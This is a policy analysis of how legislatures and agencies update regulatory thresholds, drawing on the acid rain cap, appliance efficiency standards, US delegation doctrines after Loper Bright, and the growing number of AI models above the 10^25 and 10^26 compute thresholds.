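North Carolina challenged the rule because it allowed too much trading between states, and several power companies challenged the EPA's authority to cancel allowances. In *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears most challenges to national environmental rules, agreed with both and struck down the whole rule.

The court told the power companies that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and that "no statute confers authority on EPA to terminate or limit Title IV allowances" (Title IV is the acid rain part of the Act). The 1990 law said that nothing limited the power of the United States to end or restrict allowances, but the EPA accepted that this clause did not give it that authority.

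The court also doubted that the old number suited the new purpose. Congress had shared out the allowances to deal with acid rain, using data from 1985 to 1987, and the EPA had not explained how a percentage of that total could determine the right level of fine particles in 2015. The agency had chosen the percentage partly to keep a successful programme going. The court thought this might be a valid goal, but the section on pollution between states did not allow the EPA to pursue it.

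North Carolina won its challenge to the design of the trading scheme. The law required each state to stop its own harmful contribution. Under the rule, however, power stations in Alabama could in theory have bought enough allowances to avoid cutting emissions, leaving the air in Davidson County, North Carolina, no cleaner. So the trading that had made the acid rain programme cheap conflicted with the only power the EPA had to reduce the particles.

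In December 2008 the court changed its order and left the rule in force until the EPA could replace it, because the air would have been dirtier without it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008).

Allowance prices had been stable for most of the programme's first decade. They rose to more than $1,200 a ton in 2005, partly because companies expected the new rule to make allowances scarcer. Hurricanes, which disrupted gas supplies, and damage to coal railways also contributed. Prices had fallen to $315 by the day of the ruling, 11 July 2008, and dropped to $115 that day. The EPA's replacement rule, issued in 2011, set limits for each state and allowed much less trading. At the EPA's 2012 auction an allowance sold for 56 cents.

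Pollution did not rise when the price fell, because emissions were already well below the cap and the state limits were going to require further cuts. But the original cap no longer constrained anyone, and the allowances that companies had saved were almost worthless. Schmalensee and Stavins warn that this may make investors less willing to trust markets that governments create. Congress never changed the cap, so the government had to tighten the limits by another route, and the programme lost its value as a result.

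The replacement rule also went through the courts, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2014, twelve years after President Bush asked Congress for a lower cap.

### Changed use, better measurement and new knowledge

The email rule became outdated because people began to use email differently. Congress had treated a message's age as evidence that its owner had abandoned it, but this stopped being a good assumption once cheap storage let people keep their messages. An agency with the power to adjust only the number of days could have done little, since an owner may still want a ten-year-old message. US export officials similarly could not correct a poor measure of computing power by raising the limit. The useful fix was to drop age as a test, as the House bills proposed.

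The Delaney Clause became outdated mainly because measurement improved. This made the requirement stricter, although its wording stayed the same and no official decided to tighten it. Drafters can avoid this by specifying a permitted level or a testing method, though either can also go out of date. Capability definitions in AI laws have a similar weakness. If a law covers any model that testers find able to help build a weapon, it will cover more models as testers get better at bringing out what a model can do, even if the models don't change. This might be desirable, but legislators should decide it deliberately.

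The acid rain cap became outdated because scientists learned more about the harm. The program still measured the right emissions accurately and did what Congress had designed it to do. Of the three rules, this one would have benefited most from a power to revise the number, because the EPA had evidence on both the benefits and the costs, and a working market through which to make the change. But an agency that could lower the cap could also have raised it under a less sympathetic president, unless Congress had allowed only stricter limits, as it had already done for household appliances.

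## Light bulb and appliance standards: a floor in the statute and an agency above it

In 1987, Congress wrote minimum efficiency levels for central air conditioners, furnaces and other household products into the statute. The Department of Energy must review these levels and may raise them, but it cannot lower them because of an *anti-backsliding rule*, which bars an agency by statute from weakening a standard it has already set.

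Congress had tried delegation alone first, as the Second Circuit recounted in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress set up efficiency labels and voluntary targets, and in 1978 it told the department to set binding standards instead. The department missed several deadlines, then decided in 1983 that none of the nine products on Congress's priority list should have a standard. A federal appeals court found no support for that decision in the evidence. By then the original law was ten years old and the country still had no standards. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had sued the department, negotiated a compromise with appliance makers, and Congress enacted it in 1987.

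Under the current statute, published by GovInfo, a new standard must achieve the largest improvement that is technologically feasible and economically justified. Since 2007 the department has had to review each standard within six years and either propose a stricter one or publish a finding that no change is needed. After such a finding, it must review the standard again within three years. Manufacturers usually get three or five years to comply with a new standard, depending on the product.

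### The 2004 ruling on air conditioners

That gap between publication and compliance led to the main court case on the anti-backsliding rule. In 1987 Congress had required the most common type of central air conditioner to reach a SEER rating of 10, which measures cooling against electricity used over a season. The department should have decided by 1994 whether to raise this minimum, but it published its decision on 22 January 2001, two days after President Clinton left office. The new minimum was 13 for machines made from January 2006.

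Eleven days later the new Bush administration postponed the rule's effective date without asking for comments, citing a memo from the president's chief of staff. In May 2002 it lowered the standard from 13 to 12, according to *Industry reacts to reversal on efficiency*, a report in the trade magazine ACHR News. NRDC, ten states and consumer groups sued.

The dispute was about when the anti-backsliding rule starts to apply. The department argued that it could choose the date, and that until then it could reduce any standard that had not yet taken effect. The court held instead that the department may not reduce a standard once it has published it in the Federal Register, according to Columbia Law School's *NRDC v. Abraham*. If the department had won, a new administration could have undone most of the standards its predecessor issued late in its term.

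The protection covers only published standards. In 2016 officials signed four standards but did not publish them, and the next administration left them unpublished until a court ordered their release. They came out in January 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026).

### The light bulb backstop

An anti-backsliding rule cannot make an agency act, so Congress used a *backstop*, a rule in the statute that takes effect automatically if the agency does not act. The best-known example, in the energy act of 2007, covers general service lamps, which are roughly ordinary household bulbs.

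Engineers measure a bulb's efficiency in lumens (units of visible light) per watt of power. In 1992 Congress had required incandescent reflector bulbs, a type used in spotlights, to give between 10.5 and 15 lumens per watt. The 2007 backstop was 45, which ordinary incandescent bulbs could not reach. The act set out four steps:

1. By 1 January 2014, the department had to start a rulemaking on whether to tighten the standards for general service lamps and whether to keep exemptions for certain incandescent bulbs.
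2. The rulemaking had to look beyond incandescent technology and consider a minimum of 45 lumens per watt.
3. If the department decided to change the standards for incandescent bulbs, it had to publish the final rule by 1 January 2017 and give manufacturers at least three years to comply.
4. If the department failed to complete a rulemaking along these lines, or its rule saved less energy than a 45-lumen minimum would, it had to ban the sale of bulbs below 45 lumens per watt from 1 January 2020.

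The department started work in December 2013, but since 2011 Congress's spending laws had barred it from using money to implement or enforce the existing incandescent standards. In March 2016 the department concluded that it could not do the analysis the 2007 act required, and that the backstop would therefore apply. On 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration, it published two rules that ended several exemptions, so that the 45-lumen-per-watt minimum would cover more kinds of bulb. The spending ban expired that May.

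The Trump administration took the opposite view. In September 2019 the department withdrew the wider definitions and found that nothing had triggered the backstop. It reasoned that the 2017 deadline applied only if it had first decided that the incandescent standards should change, which it had not. On 27 December 2019, five days before the ban was due to start, it decided that the standards did not need changing because stricter ones were not economically justified.

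This argument had some basis in the text, since the deadline clause begins with "if". But it would have let the department avoid the backstop by never making a decision, the failure the backstop was meant to prevent. Fifteen states, New York City, the District of Columbia and several campaign groups sued. In a brief posted by the NYU School of Law, the states also argued that the anti-backsliding rule barred the department from withdrawing the 2017 definitions. The court put the cases on hold before ruling on either point.

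The Department of Energy under Biden then reversed the finding in *Energy Conservation Program* (2022). The department now said the structure of the act showed that Congress expected an answer by January 2017. For example, the act let California and Nevada adopt the new federal rule or the backstop from January 2018, which would make little sense if nobody knew by then which one applied. The department also admitted that its 2019 analysis had considered a 45-lumen standard only for incandescent bulbs and had never compared the savings from its own rules with those from the backstop. Either failure was enough to trigger the ban. The department did not have to show that the 45-lumen level was economically justified, because Congress had required it.

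By the department's account, the ban should have started in January 2020, so the backstop was more than two years late. The weakness was the act's wording that the Secretary of Energy "shall prohibit" the sale of inefficient bulbs, which left the department to find that it had failed and then issue the ban. Manufacturers had argued in 2019 that the clause could not take effect by itself. Opponents of the 2022 rule pointed out that Congress had written many appliance standards that apply from a stated date, and could have done the same here.

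The 45-lumen-per-watt floor has so far remained in place under the current administration. Congress revoked three efficiency rules in 2025, but none covered household bulbs, and the backstop is still in the statute. The anti-backsliding rule should now make it harder to repeat the 2019 manoeuvre, although no court has decided whether the rule protects definitions as well as numerical standards.

### Missed deadlines

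The department often misses deadlines. It had missed 17 by 1997 and 25 by 2005. In 2021 it reported that 33 rulemakings were late, about half the standards it manages, and 25 of the 33 were overdue six-year reviews. It says a rulemaking typically takes at least three years, and it covers more than 60 product categories. For most of these products, the only remedy for a missed deadline is a lawsuit. One settlement committed the department to issuing 20 overdue rules during 2023 and 2024.

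Until a late review is finished, the old standard stays in force. This limits the damage from the delay but lets the standard fall behind the technology. A backstop gives the agency a reason to finish, and lets everyone else know what will happen if it doesn't.

Congress also tied some backstops to sales instead of a date. It worried that shoppers would switch to exempt specialty bulbs, such as those built to withstand vibration, so the 2007 act required the department to compare each year's sales of these bulbs with a forecast based on past growth. If sales of vibration-resistant bulbs were at least double the forecast, the department had a year to write a new standard. If it missed that deadline, it had to cap the bulbs at 40 watts and require shops to sell them one to a package.

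### The rollback proposals of 2025

In May 2025 the department announced 47 deregulatory actions, 24 of them about efficiency standards. In many of the proposals, it said that existing standards were not economically justified, although it had found them justified when it issued them. It made two main arguments that the anti-backsliding rule did not prohibit the proposals.

One of the department's arguments was that the rule against weakening standards protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute. Congress had set the minimum efficiency rating for air conditioners at 10, the Clinton administration raised it to 13, and the Bush administration cut it to 12. The cut would have been lawful on the department's argument, because 12 is above 10, but the court held that it was unlawful. The department has some support from a 1987 Senate report, quoted by the court, according to which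 new standards may not be lower than "those established by the legislation". But the statute forbids any amendment that reduces the minimum required efficiency, whoever set that minimum.

The other, narrower argument was that the rule applies only to products that the statute itself designates as covered. It would expose only products that the department had added to the programme.

By September 2026 the department had not finalised any of the 17 rescissions of product standards it had proposed, according to Joanna Mauer of the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which supports the standards. She was quoted in *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*, an article in The Western Journal, a conservative news site. Counts of the proposals vary, and the Congressional Research Service lists 21 proposed rules. The department issued two other actions as final rules,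 which took effect and deregulated the products they covered.

It is hard to tell how much of this delay the anti-backsliding rule caused. A coalition of Democratic-led states was ready to sue, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances*. But manufacturers also objected, because they had already paid to redesign their products and a rollback would have helped competitors who had not. No court has ruled on the department's new arguments.

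Meanwhile the government found ways to loosen the programme that the rule does not cover:

- **Congress.** It can revoke any standard, as it did for certain gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators in 2025. In February 2026 the House passed a bill, H.R. 4626, that would let the department revoke standards and would end the six-year reviews. The committee's version, in a report by the U.S. House of Representatives, would still treat revoked standards as in effect for the section of the law that limits state standards, so states could not easily fill the gap.
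- **Courts.** In August 2026 judges ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 standard for stoves and ovens, as Farah (2026), in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*, reported.
- **Enforcement.** A standard for commercial water heaters was due to apply from 6 October 2026. The department said in May that it would not seek civil penalties over equipment made in the first year, citing a pending lawsuit.
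- **Procedure.** In July 2026 the department proposed binding itself to extra steps before it tightens a standard, while keeping more flexibility for deregulation, according to The National Law Review's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process*. A new standard would also have to cut a product's energy use by 10 percent, or save a large fixed amount, over 30 years.

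The procedural change could matter most, because it would leave every existing standard in place but stop the floor from rising. In *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*, Walton (2026) reports that manufacturers welcomed a more predictable process but did not want the changes to apply to standards the department had already finalised. A later administration could undo the change, as the Biden administration did with a similar 2020 rule.

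### Locked-in mistakes

The department's policy argument for the rollbacks was that a standard can make economic sense when officials adopt it and stop making sense later. This is the main objection to any one-way rule. The department sets standards by forecasting energy prices and shopping habits 30 years ahead, and its forecasts can be wrong. When it reassessed industrial pumps in 2021, it cut its estimate of the savings from the most efficient option by about a third. Officials may also be slower to approve an increase if they know it is permanent.

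Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) replies that companies have more reason to find cheaper ways of meeting the current standard if they know they cannot lobby for a weaker one. Technical progress also tends to make a fixed efficiency standard easier to meet, so a standard that was set too strictly often becomes less of a problem over time.

The statute deals with the objection mostly by catching mistakes before they become permanent. The department may not adopt a standard if opponents show that it would probably remove useful features or sizes from the market. It must set a separate level for products that use a different fuel or have a special feature that justifies their own level. Small manufacturers can get an exemption of up to two years if the standard would otherwise reduce competition. For light bulbs, the department may lower a standard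 when another federal action, such as a restriction on materials, has made the bulbs less efficient. But the statute has no general exception for a standard that turns out to be a bad idea, and undoing such a standard takes an act of Congress.

### A compute threshold that could only get stricter

An efficiency standard sets how well a product must perform, while a compute threshold determines which models the law covers. Better engineering makes a fixed efficiency standard easier to meet, so an agency that can only tighten it is usually moving in the right direction. A fixed compute threshold can come to cover too many models or too few, so an agency may need to move it in either direction.

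For a compute threshold, "stricter" means lower. Suppose an agency cuts a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations after a model trained with 3 × 10^25 turns out to be dangerous. Some years later, universities routinely train models of that size and officials know how to manage the risks. Under a stricter-only rule, the agency could not raise the threshold back to 10^26.

Such a rule would make sense only under three fairly demanding conditions. The law would have to target a fixed level of danger, since a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as models improve. The danger from a given amount of training compute would have to stay the same or grow, so better training methods would have to raise it at least as much as better defences reduce it. Covering harmless models would also have to be cheap, because the agency could never exempt them. A short annual report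 might be cheap enough, but a mandatory outside audit probably would not be.

Drafters would have to protect the definitions and the choice of measure as well as the number. In 2019 the Department of Energy kept the figure of 45 lumens per watt but narrowed the definition of a bulb. An AI agency could similarly keep a threshold of 10^26 operations but stop counting the compute used for fine-tuning. If it replaced compute with another measure, some models would come under the law and others would drop out, and a court would have to decide whether that counted as weakening.

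A one-way rule fits developers' duties better than it fits the threshold. A legislature could bar an agency from weakening the required safety tests but let it move the threshold in either direction.

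## What US courts allow a legislature to leave to an agency

An agency that sets or revises a threshold may have to defend it in court. Companies challenging a rule often argue that Congress never gave the agency the power to issue it, as power companies did in 2008 when they defeated the EPA's attempt to tighten the acid rain cap. Judges consider how much weight to give the agency's reading of the statute, whether Congress granted the power clearly enough, and whether the Constitution allows Congress to grant that much power. The doctrines below apply to federal agencies. State courts apply their own versions, so a California court would judge a state agency's threshold mostly under California law.

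### Deference before and after 2024

For forty years federal courts followed a test from Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council, a 1984 case about what the EPA could treat as a "stationary source" of air pollution. A judge first asked whether Congress had answered the exact question in dispute and, if it had, followed that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read it differently. The Supreme Court later explained that it presumed Congress wanted agencies to fill the gaps it left. An agency could change its reading and still receive deference.

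The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review agency decisions, requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. They reasoned that an ambiguity in a statute may be a drafting accident, so it does not show that Congress meant to transfer power to an agency. In their view, a statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and judges must find it.

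Judges may still use an agency's reading of a statute as guidance. They give it more weight if the agency reasoned carefully, relied on facts within its expertise, adopted the reading soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since. The last two factors count against an agency that updates its reading. An agency that interprets "frontier model" one way for eight years and then changes its interpretation will have a weaker case than one that kept its original interpretation.

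But Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. The Court noted that some statutes "expressly delegate" the power to define a particular term. One of its examples was a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives another example from pesticide law, where a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one. Other statutes tell an agency to fill in details, or use flexible words such as "reasonable". The best reading of these statutes is that the agency decides, so a judge checks only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave sound reasons.

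After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorize agencies to define statutory terms, and the opinion lists statutes that do so and treats them as valid. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024), a legal commentary, likewise concludes that courts will review true delegations as they did before. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook published by the policy group Aspen Digital, tells policymakers to get definitions right in the statute because, after the decision, they "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies". As a statement of law, this is wrong except for implied delegation, where Congress can no longer count on courts to treat a vague term as a grant of power. A legislator who took the handbook literally might fix every parameter in the statute for no legal reason.

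### The small electric motors case

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses a dispute about electric motors to illustrate the change. In 1992 Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for small electric motors where they were feasible and worthwhile. The statute defines a small electric motor as a "NEMA general purpose alternating current single-speed induction motor" with a two-digit frame number under MG1-1987. NEMA is the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, and MG1-1987 is the 1987 edition of its motor standard.

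A motor's frame number is the height of its shaft above its feet, in inches, multiplied by 16. On a size 56 motor, the largest of the two-digit frames the department identified, the shaft sits three and a half inches above the feet. The definition doesn't limit the motor's power.

In March 2010 the department set standards for motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and NEMA sued. It argued that Congress had adopted the tables in MG1-1987, which rate small motors only up to one horsepower, or up to a half or three quarters at some speeds. The department pointed out that manufacturers' own catalogues advertised general-purpose motors of up to three horsepower in two-digit frames. The whole rule was at stake, because the department had included the larger motors in the calculations that justified it.

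In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states, upheld the rule by two votes to one. Applying *Chevron*, the majority found that the definition did not clearly exclude the larger motors and that the department's reading was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought Congress had adopted the whole publication. He cited a House committee report that described the motors as having "less than one horsepower", and added that motor technology developed since 1992 could not extend the department's authority.

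*Legal Considerations* expects that a similar rule would be harder to defend today. The statute tells the department to set standards for small motors but not to define them, so the department would have to argue that the power to set standards implies the power to define the motors. If the court disagreed, it would adopt the reading it thought better.

The department might still win that comparison. The majority thought the wording and grammar favoured it, and noted that Congress had written a range of 1 to 200 horsepower for larger motors elsewhere in the same act, so it knew how to limit power when it wanted to. The change matters most in close cases. A judge who thought the definition ambiguous but found NEMA's reading slightly better would have had to uphold the rule in 2011, and would have to strike it down now. (The 2011 decision still stands, because Loper Bright did not reopen earlier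 rulings that upheld particular agency actions.)

Loper Bright also affects an agency's ability to update its reading of a statute. The 1987 edition of the standard counted only motors with open housings as general-purpose, while a later edition included enclosed ones. Environmental groups wanted the department to regulate enclosed motors too. It declined, but the majority deliberately left the question open so that the department could change its mind. A court today could not let the agency choose between the two readings. If it had to decide whether the definition covered enclosed motors, its answer would stand until Congress or a later court changed it.

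### How much power Congress can hand over

An express delegation could still be struck down if it gave away too much power. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the *nondelegation doctrine* Congress may not pass that power on to the executive. Courts have applied the doctrine leniently, upholding statutes that give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, even one as loose as an instruction to be "generally fair and equitable". The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes in only two decisions, both in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details.

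The Court declined to tighten the doctrine in FCC v. Consumers' Research in June 2025. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Telecoms companies pay into it at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets every quarter. Congress had set no maximum, and the challengers argued that a power to raise money needed a numerical cap. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute's requirement of "sufficient" funding was an adequate limit because it prevented the FCC from collecting more than the programme needed. The majority also allowed a private company to help with the calculations, since the FCC kept the final say. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito.

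If Congress can let an agency set a levy without a numerical cap, it can probably let one set a compute threshold without specifying a range. Congress should still state what the threshold is for. *Legal Considerations* notes that courts expect almost no guidance for minor technical definitions but substantial guidance for rules that affect the whole economy, and the definition of a frontier model could end up in either category.

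### Major questions

Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization". The doctrine lets Congress delegate such a power if it does so explicitly. The Supreme Court first used the name in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), when it rejected an EPA rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency claims to find a sweeping new power in an old statute. In 2023 the Court used the doctrine to stop the Biden administration from cancelling student loans under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules. It read "modify" as allowing only modest adjustments.

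In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three, led by Justice Kagan, said that an ordinary reading of the text was enough. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains, only the parts that a majority joined are binding, so the doctrine is formally unchanged. It is not obviously weaker either, since the three dissenters argued that the authorisation was clear and did not reject the doctrine.

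The part of the opinion that all six justices joined may be more useful to people drafting AI laws. The Court observed that when Congress lets a president set tariffs, it does so "clearly and with careful constraints". A clause that names the power it grants and sets limits on that power would therefore appeal to justices on both sides of the debate over the major questions doctrine.

### A check on officials or a brake on technical rules

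Supporters of these doctrines say that elected legislators should make the important choices. In their view, Chevron let agencies change the law by changing their interpretation of it, so nobody could rely on it. The majority in Loper Bright rejected the argument that judges lack the expertise for technical matters. It reasoned that judges hear from experts on both sides, can draw on the agency's own experience and have long interpreted technical statutes. If judges get it wrong, Congress can amend the law.

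Justice Kagan, dissenting, warned that judges would now have the leading role on scientific questions, including "[w]hat rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" In *West Virginia* she had argued that Congress uses broad language because it cannot foresee what an agency will face. *Legal Considerations* describes her warning about AI as probably somewhat overstated, but predicts that agencies will regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits. *SCOTUS Strikes Down Trump's Tariffs, Failing to Solve Any Problems and Creating New Ones* (Tucker 2026), a commentary for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, calls the major questions doctrine deregulatory.

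Loper Bright ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes, whether an agency is tightening a rule or loosening it. In 2025, for example, the Department of Energy argued that the anti-backsliding rule protects only the efficiency levels Congress wrote itself, and a court would now have to decide independently whether that is right. The major questions doctrine mainly limits agencies that expand regulation, because a government that withdraws a rule seldom needs to claim a new power. The doctrine could obstruct an agency that extends an AI law to a new kind of model, but not one that stops enforcing the law.

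### Three ways to draft the clause

Suppose a federal statute requires developers to test frontier models and report the results, and defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Congress could add one of two sentences about updating this definition, or say nothing about it.

**"The agency may revise the compute threshold."** This is the safest delegation because the power is explicit and covers only a number. A court would mainly ask whether the agency had good reasons for the new figure, though it might also ask whether the change was really a revision. If judges read "revise" as they read "modify" in the student loans case, an agency could probably move the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 but not set it so high that no model qualified. That limit would give some protection against an agency undoing the threshold.

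The agency would have trouble if training compute stopped being the right measure. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 10^24 operations, the agency could lower the threshold to 10^24, but this would also cover many harmless models, and the agency probably could not add a capability test to separate them. The White House did change the unit for supercomputer exports in 2006 under a similarly narrow clause, but that change relaxed the controls, so exporters had little reason to sue.

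A statute that lets the agency redefine "frontier model" would allow it to switch to another measure, and *Loper Bright* would not prevent this because the power is explicit. But a power this broad could be challenged. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law under which an agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of system reaches cutting-edge abilities with little training compute. The agency then adopts a capability test. A company could argue that Congress never clearly approved licensing on these less objective criteria, and a court inclined against regulation might agree. The risk would be lower for a reporting duty than for a licence, because a licence determines whether a company can operate at all.

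This clause also gives the least protection against reversal. If the statute contains no criteria, a later administration could define the term so narrowly that it covered almost nobody, and a judge would have few limits to enforce.

**If the statute has no clause on updating**, the agency could not change the 10^26 threshold. This would also have been true under Chevron, because the number leaves nothing to interpret. Omitting the clause is therefore the safest option against both lawsuits and a hostile agency, but only Congress could respond if compute stopped being the right measure.

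A statute's silence about an agency's authority causes more trouble when the statute describes the covered models in words. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a definition that covers any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This definition would keep up with better training methods, since it would also cover a model that needed only 10^25 operations to perform that well. Developers would want to know each year roughly how much compute that level of performance required, but they could challenge a binding figure in court if the agency published it without express permission.

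Congress could write a longer clause that lets the agency revise the number and, if it finds that compute no longer identifies the models the law is meant to cover, add or substitute another measure, such as a capability test. The statute would describe those models and list the evidence the agency must consider. The description would satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, and naming capability tests would give the agency the clear authorisation that the major questions doctrine demands. The description and the list of evidence would also help a court stop an agency that tried to leave no models covered. A company could still sue over any change of measure, but it would have to attack the agency's evidence, because the statute would expressly grant the power to make the change.

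## How far the AI compute thresholds have drifted since 2023

President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation. The largest known training run at the time was GPT-4's, which the nonprofit Epoch AI estimates used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The US threshold was therefore about five times the size of that run, and the European threshold of 10^25 was about half its size.

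The US threshold initially covered only unreleased models, while the European one covered a few released models from the start. When EU negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, companies had announced four models that Epoch places at or above 10^25: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

### Counting the models above 10^25

By June 2025 the number had passed 30, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and companies announced about two more each month during 2024. Epoch's detailed list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, names 33, counting variants of the same base model as one.

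Few developers publish their training compute, so most of these figures are estimates. Where a company has disclosed the size of the model and its dataset, or the number of chips and how long they ran, Epoch calculates the compute from those. Otherwise it often estimates compute from benchmark scores, based on how much models with known compute usually needed to reach a given score. Epoch tested this method by leaving out each known model in turn and estimating its compute from the others, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

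Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33 models and instead judges them by their quality and their developers' resources. It also lists 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. The true number in mid-2025 could therefore have been several lower than 33, or a good deal higher.

Secondary reports give very different totals. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026), published by the trade site Tech Jack Solutions, reported that Epoch had counted 12 models by April 2026. In May, the site's *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* (2026) put the count at more than 30 and described a surge in under two weeks, though it said the cause was unconfirmed. Such a surge is very unlikely, because Epoch had already announced more than 30 almost a year earlier.

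The most likely explanation for the 12 is that someone counted developers instead of models, since the 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, but Epoch has not confirmed this. Other totals are lower because they are older. For example, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch count of 24. The May article is unreliable in any case. It reports that frontier training compute has been growing 44-fold a year, while Epoch's own pages give 4.4-fold for notable models and about fivefold for the largest language models.

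### Counting the models above 10^26

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. The only other such model on the mid-2025 list is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch calls that estimate speculative. In September 2026, Epoch still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to tell.

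Some important models are too close to the threshold to classify. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with 6.4 × 10^25 operations. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, says the model used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in the main stage of training, which would make it about 2 × 10^26. Only the second estimate would make GPT-4.5 a frontier model under the California definition.

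Two forecasts from spring 2025 show the number of AI models above the compute thresholds growing quickly. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for training and divided it among models of different sizes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the largest training run of each year and assumed that the compute used for other models would be distributed below it much as it was between 2010 and 2024.

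| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Models above it | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2027 | about 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2028 | 80 | not given |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | end of 2028 | not given | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | end of 2028 | not given | 103 to 306 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals, while Epoch's run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms. Epoch's forecasts also cover only "notable" models, meaning those that are state of the art, widely cited, heavily used or otherwise significant. This excludes few models near the frontier but many well below it. In 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 operations, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. As 10^26 becomes an ordinary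 size, Epoch's forecast will probably be too low.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028.

### Bigger budgets and cheaper chips

The fixed thresholds cover more models each year mainly because companies are spending more on training. Epoch found that the cost of training the largest models grew 2.4-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. At those rates, a developer that keeps pace with the industry can afford about 30 times as many operations after three years, because its budget is about 14 times larger and each dollar buys about 2.2 times as much computing power.

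Companies can also train several large models at once, and one with a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

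The Center for Data Innovation calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and argues that a regime meant for exceptional cases loses its focus if it covers hundreds of models. How serious the burden is depends on what the law requires. Publishing one safety policy for all of a company's models is much cheaper than auditing each model. Hundreds of models may also come from fairly few companies, as the 33 on Epoch's list came from 12. Epoch forecast only the number of models and left the number of developers for later work. Some laws reserve their strictest duties for large companies, which reduces the burden on small developers.

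### More ability from less compute

The thresholds also cover too little, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls each year.

If reaching some level of ability took 10^26 operations in 2023, and the number needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then the requirement after *t* years is 10^26 ÷ *g^t*. After three years, it would be about 3.7 × 10^24 operations at a threefold annual gain and about 4.6 × 10^23 at a sixfold gain.

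| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time until the requirement falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
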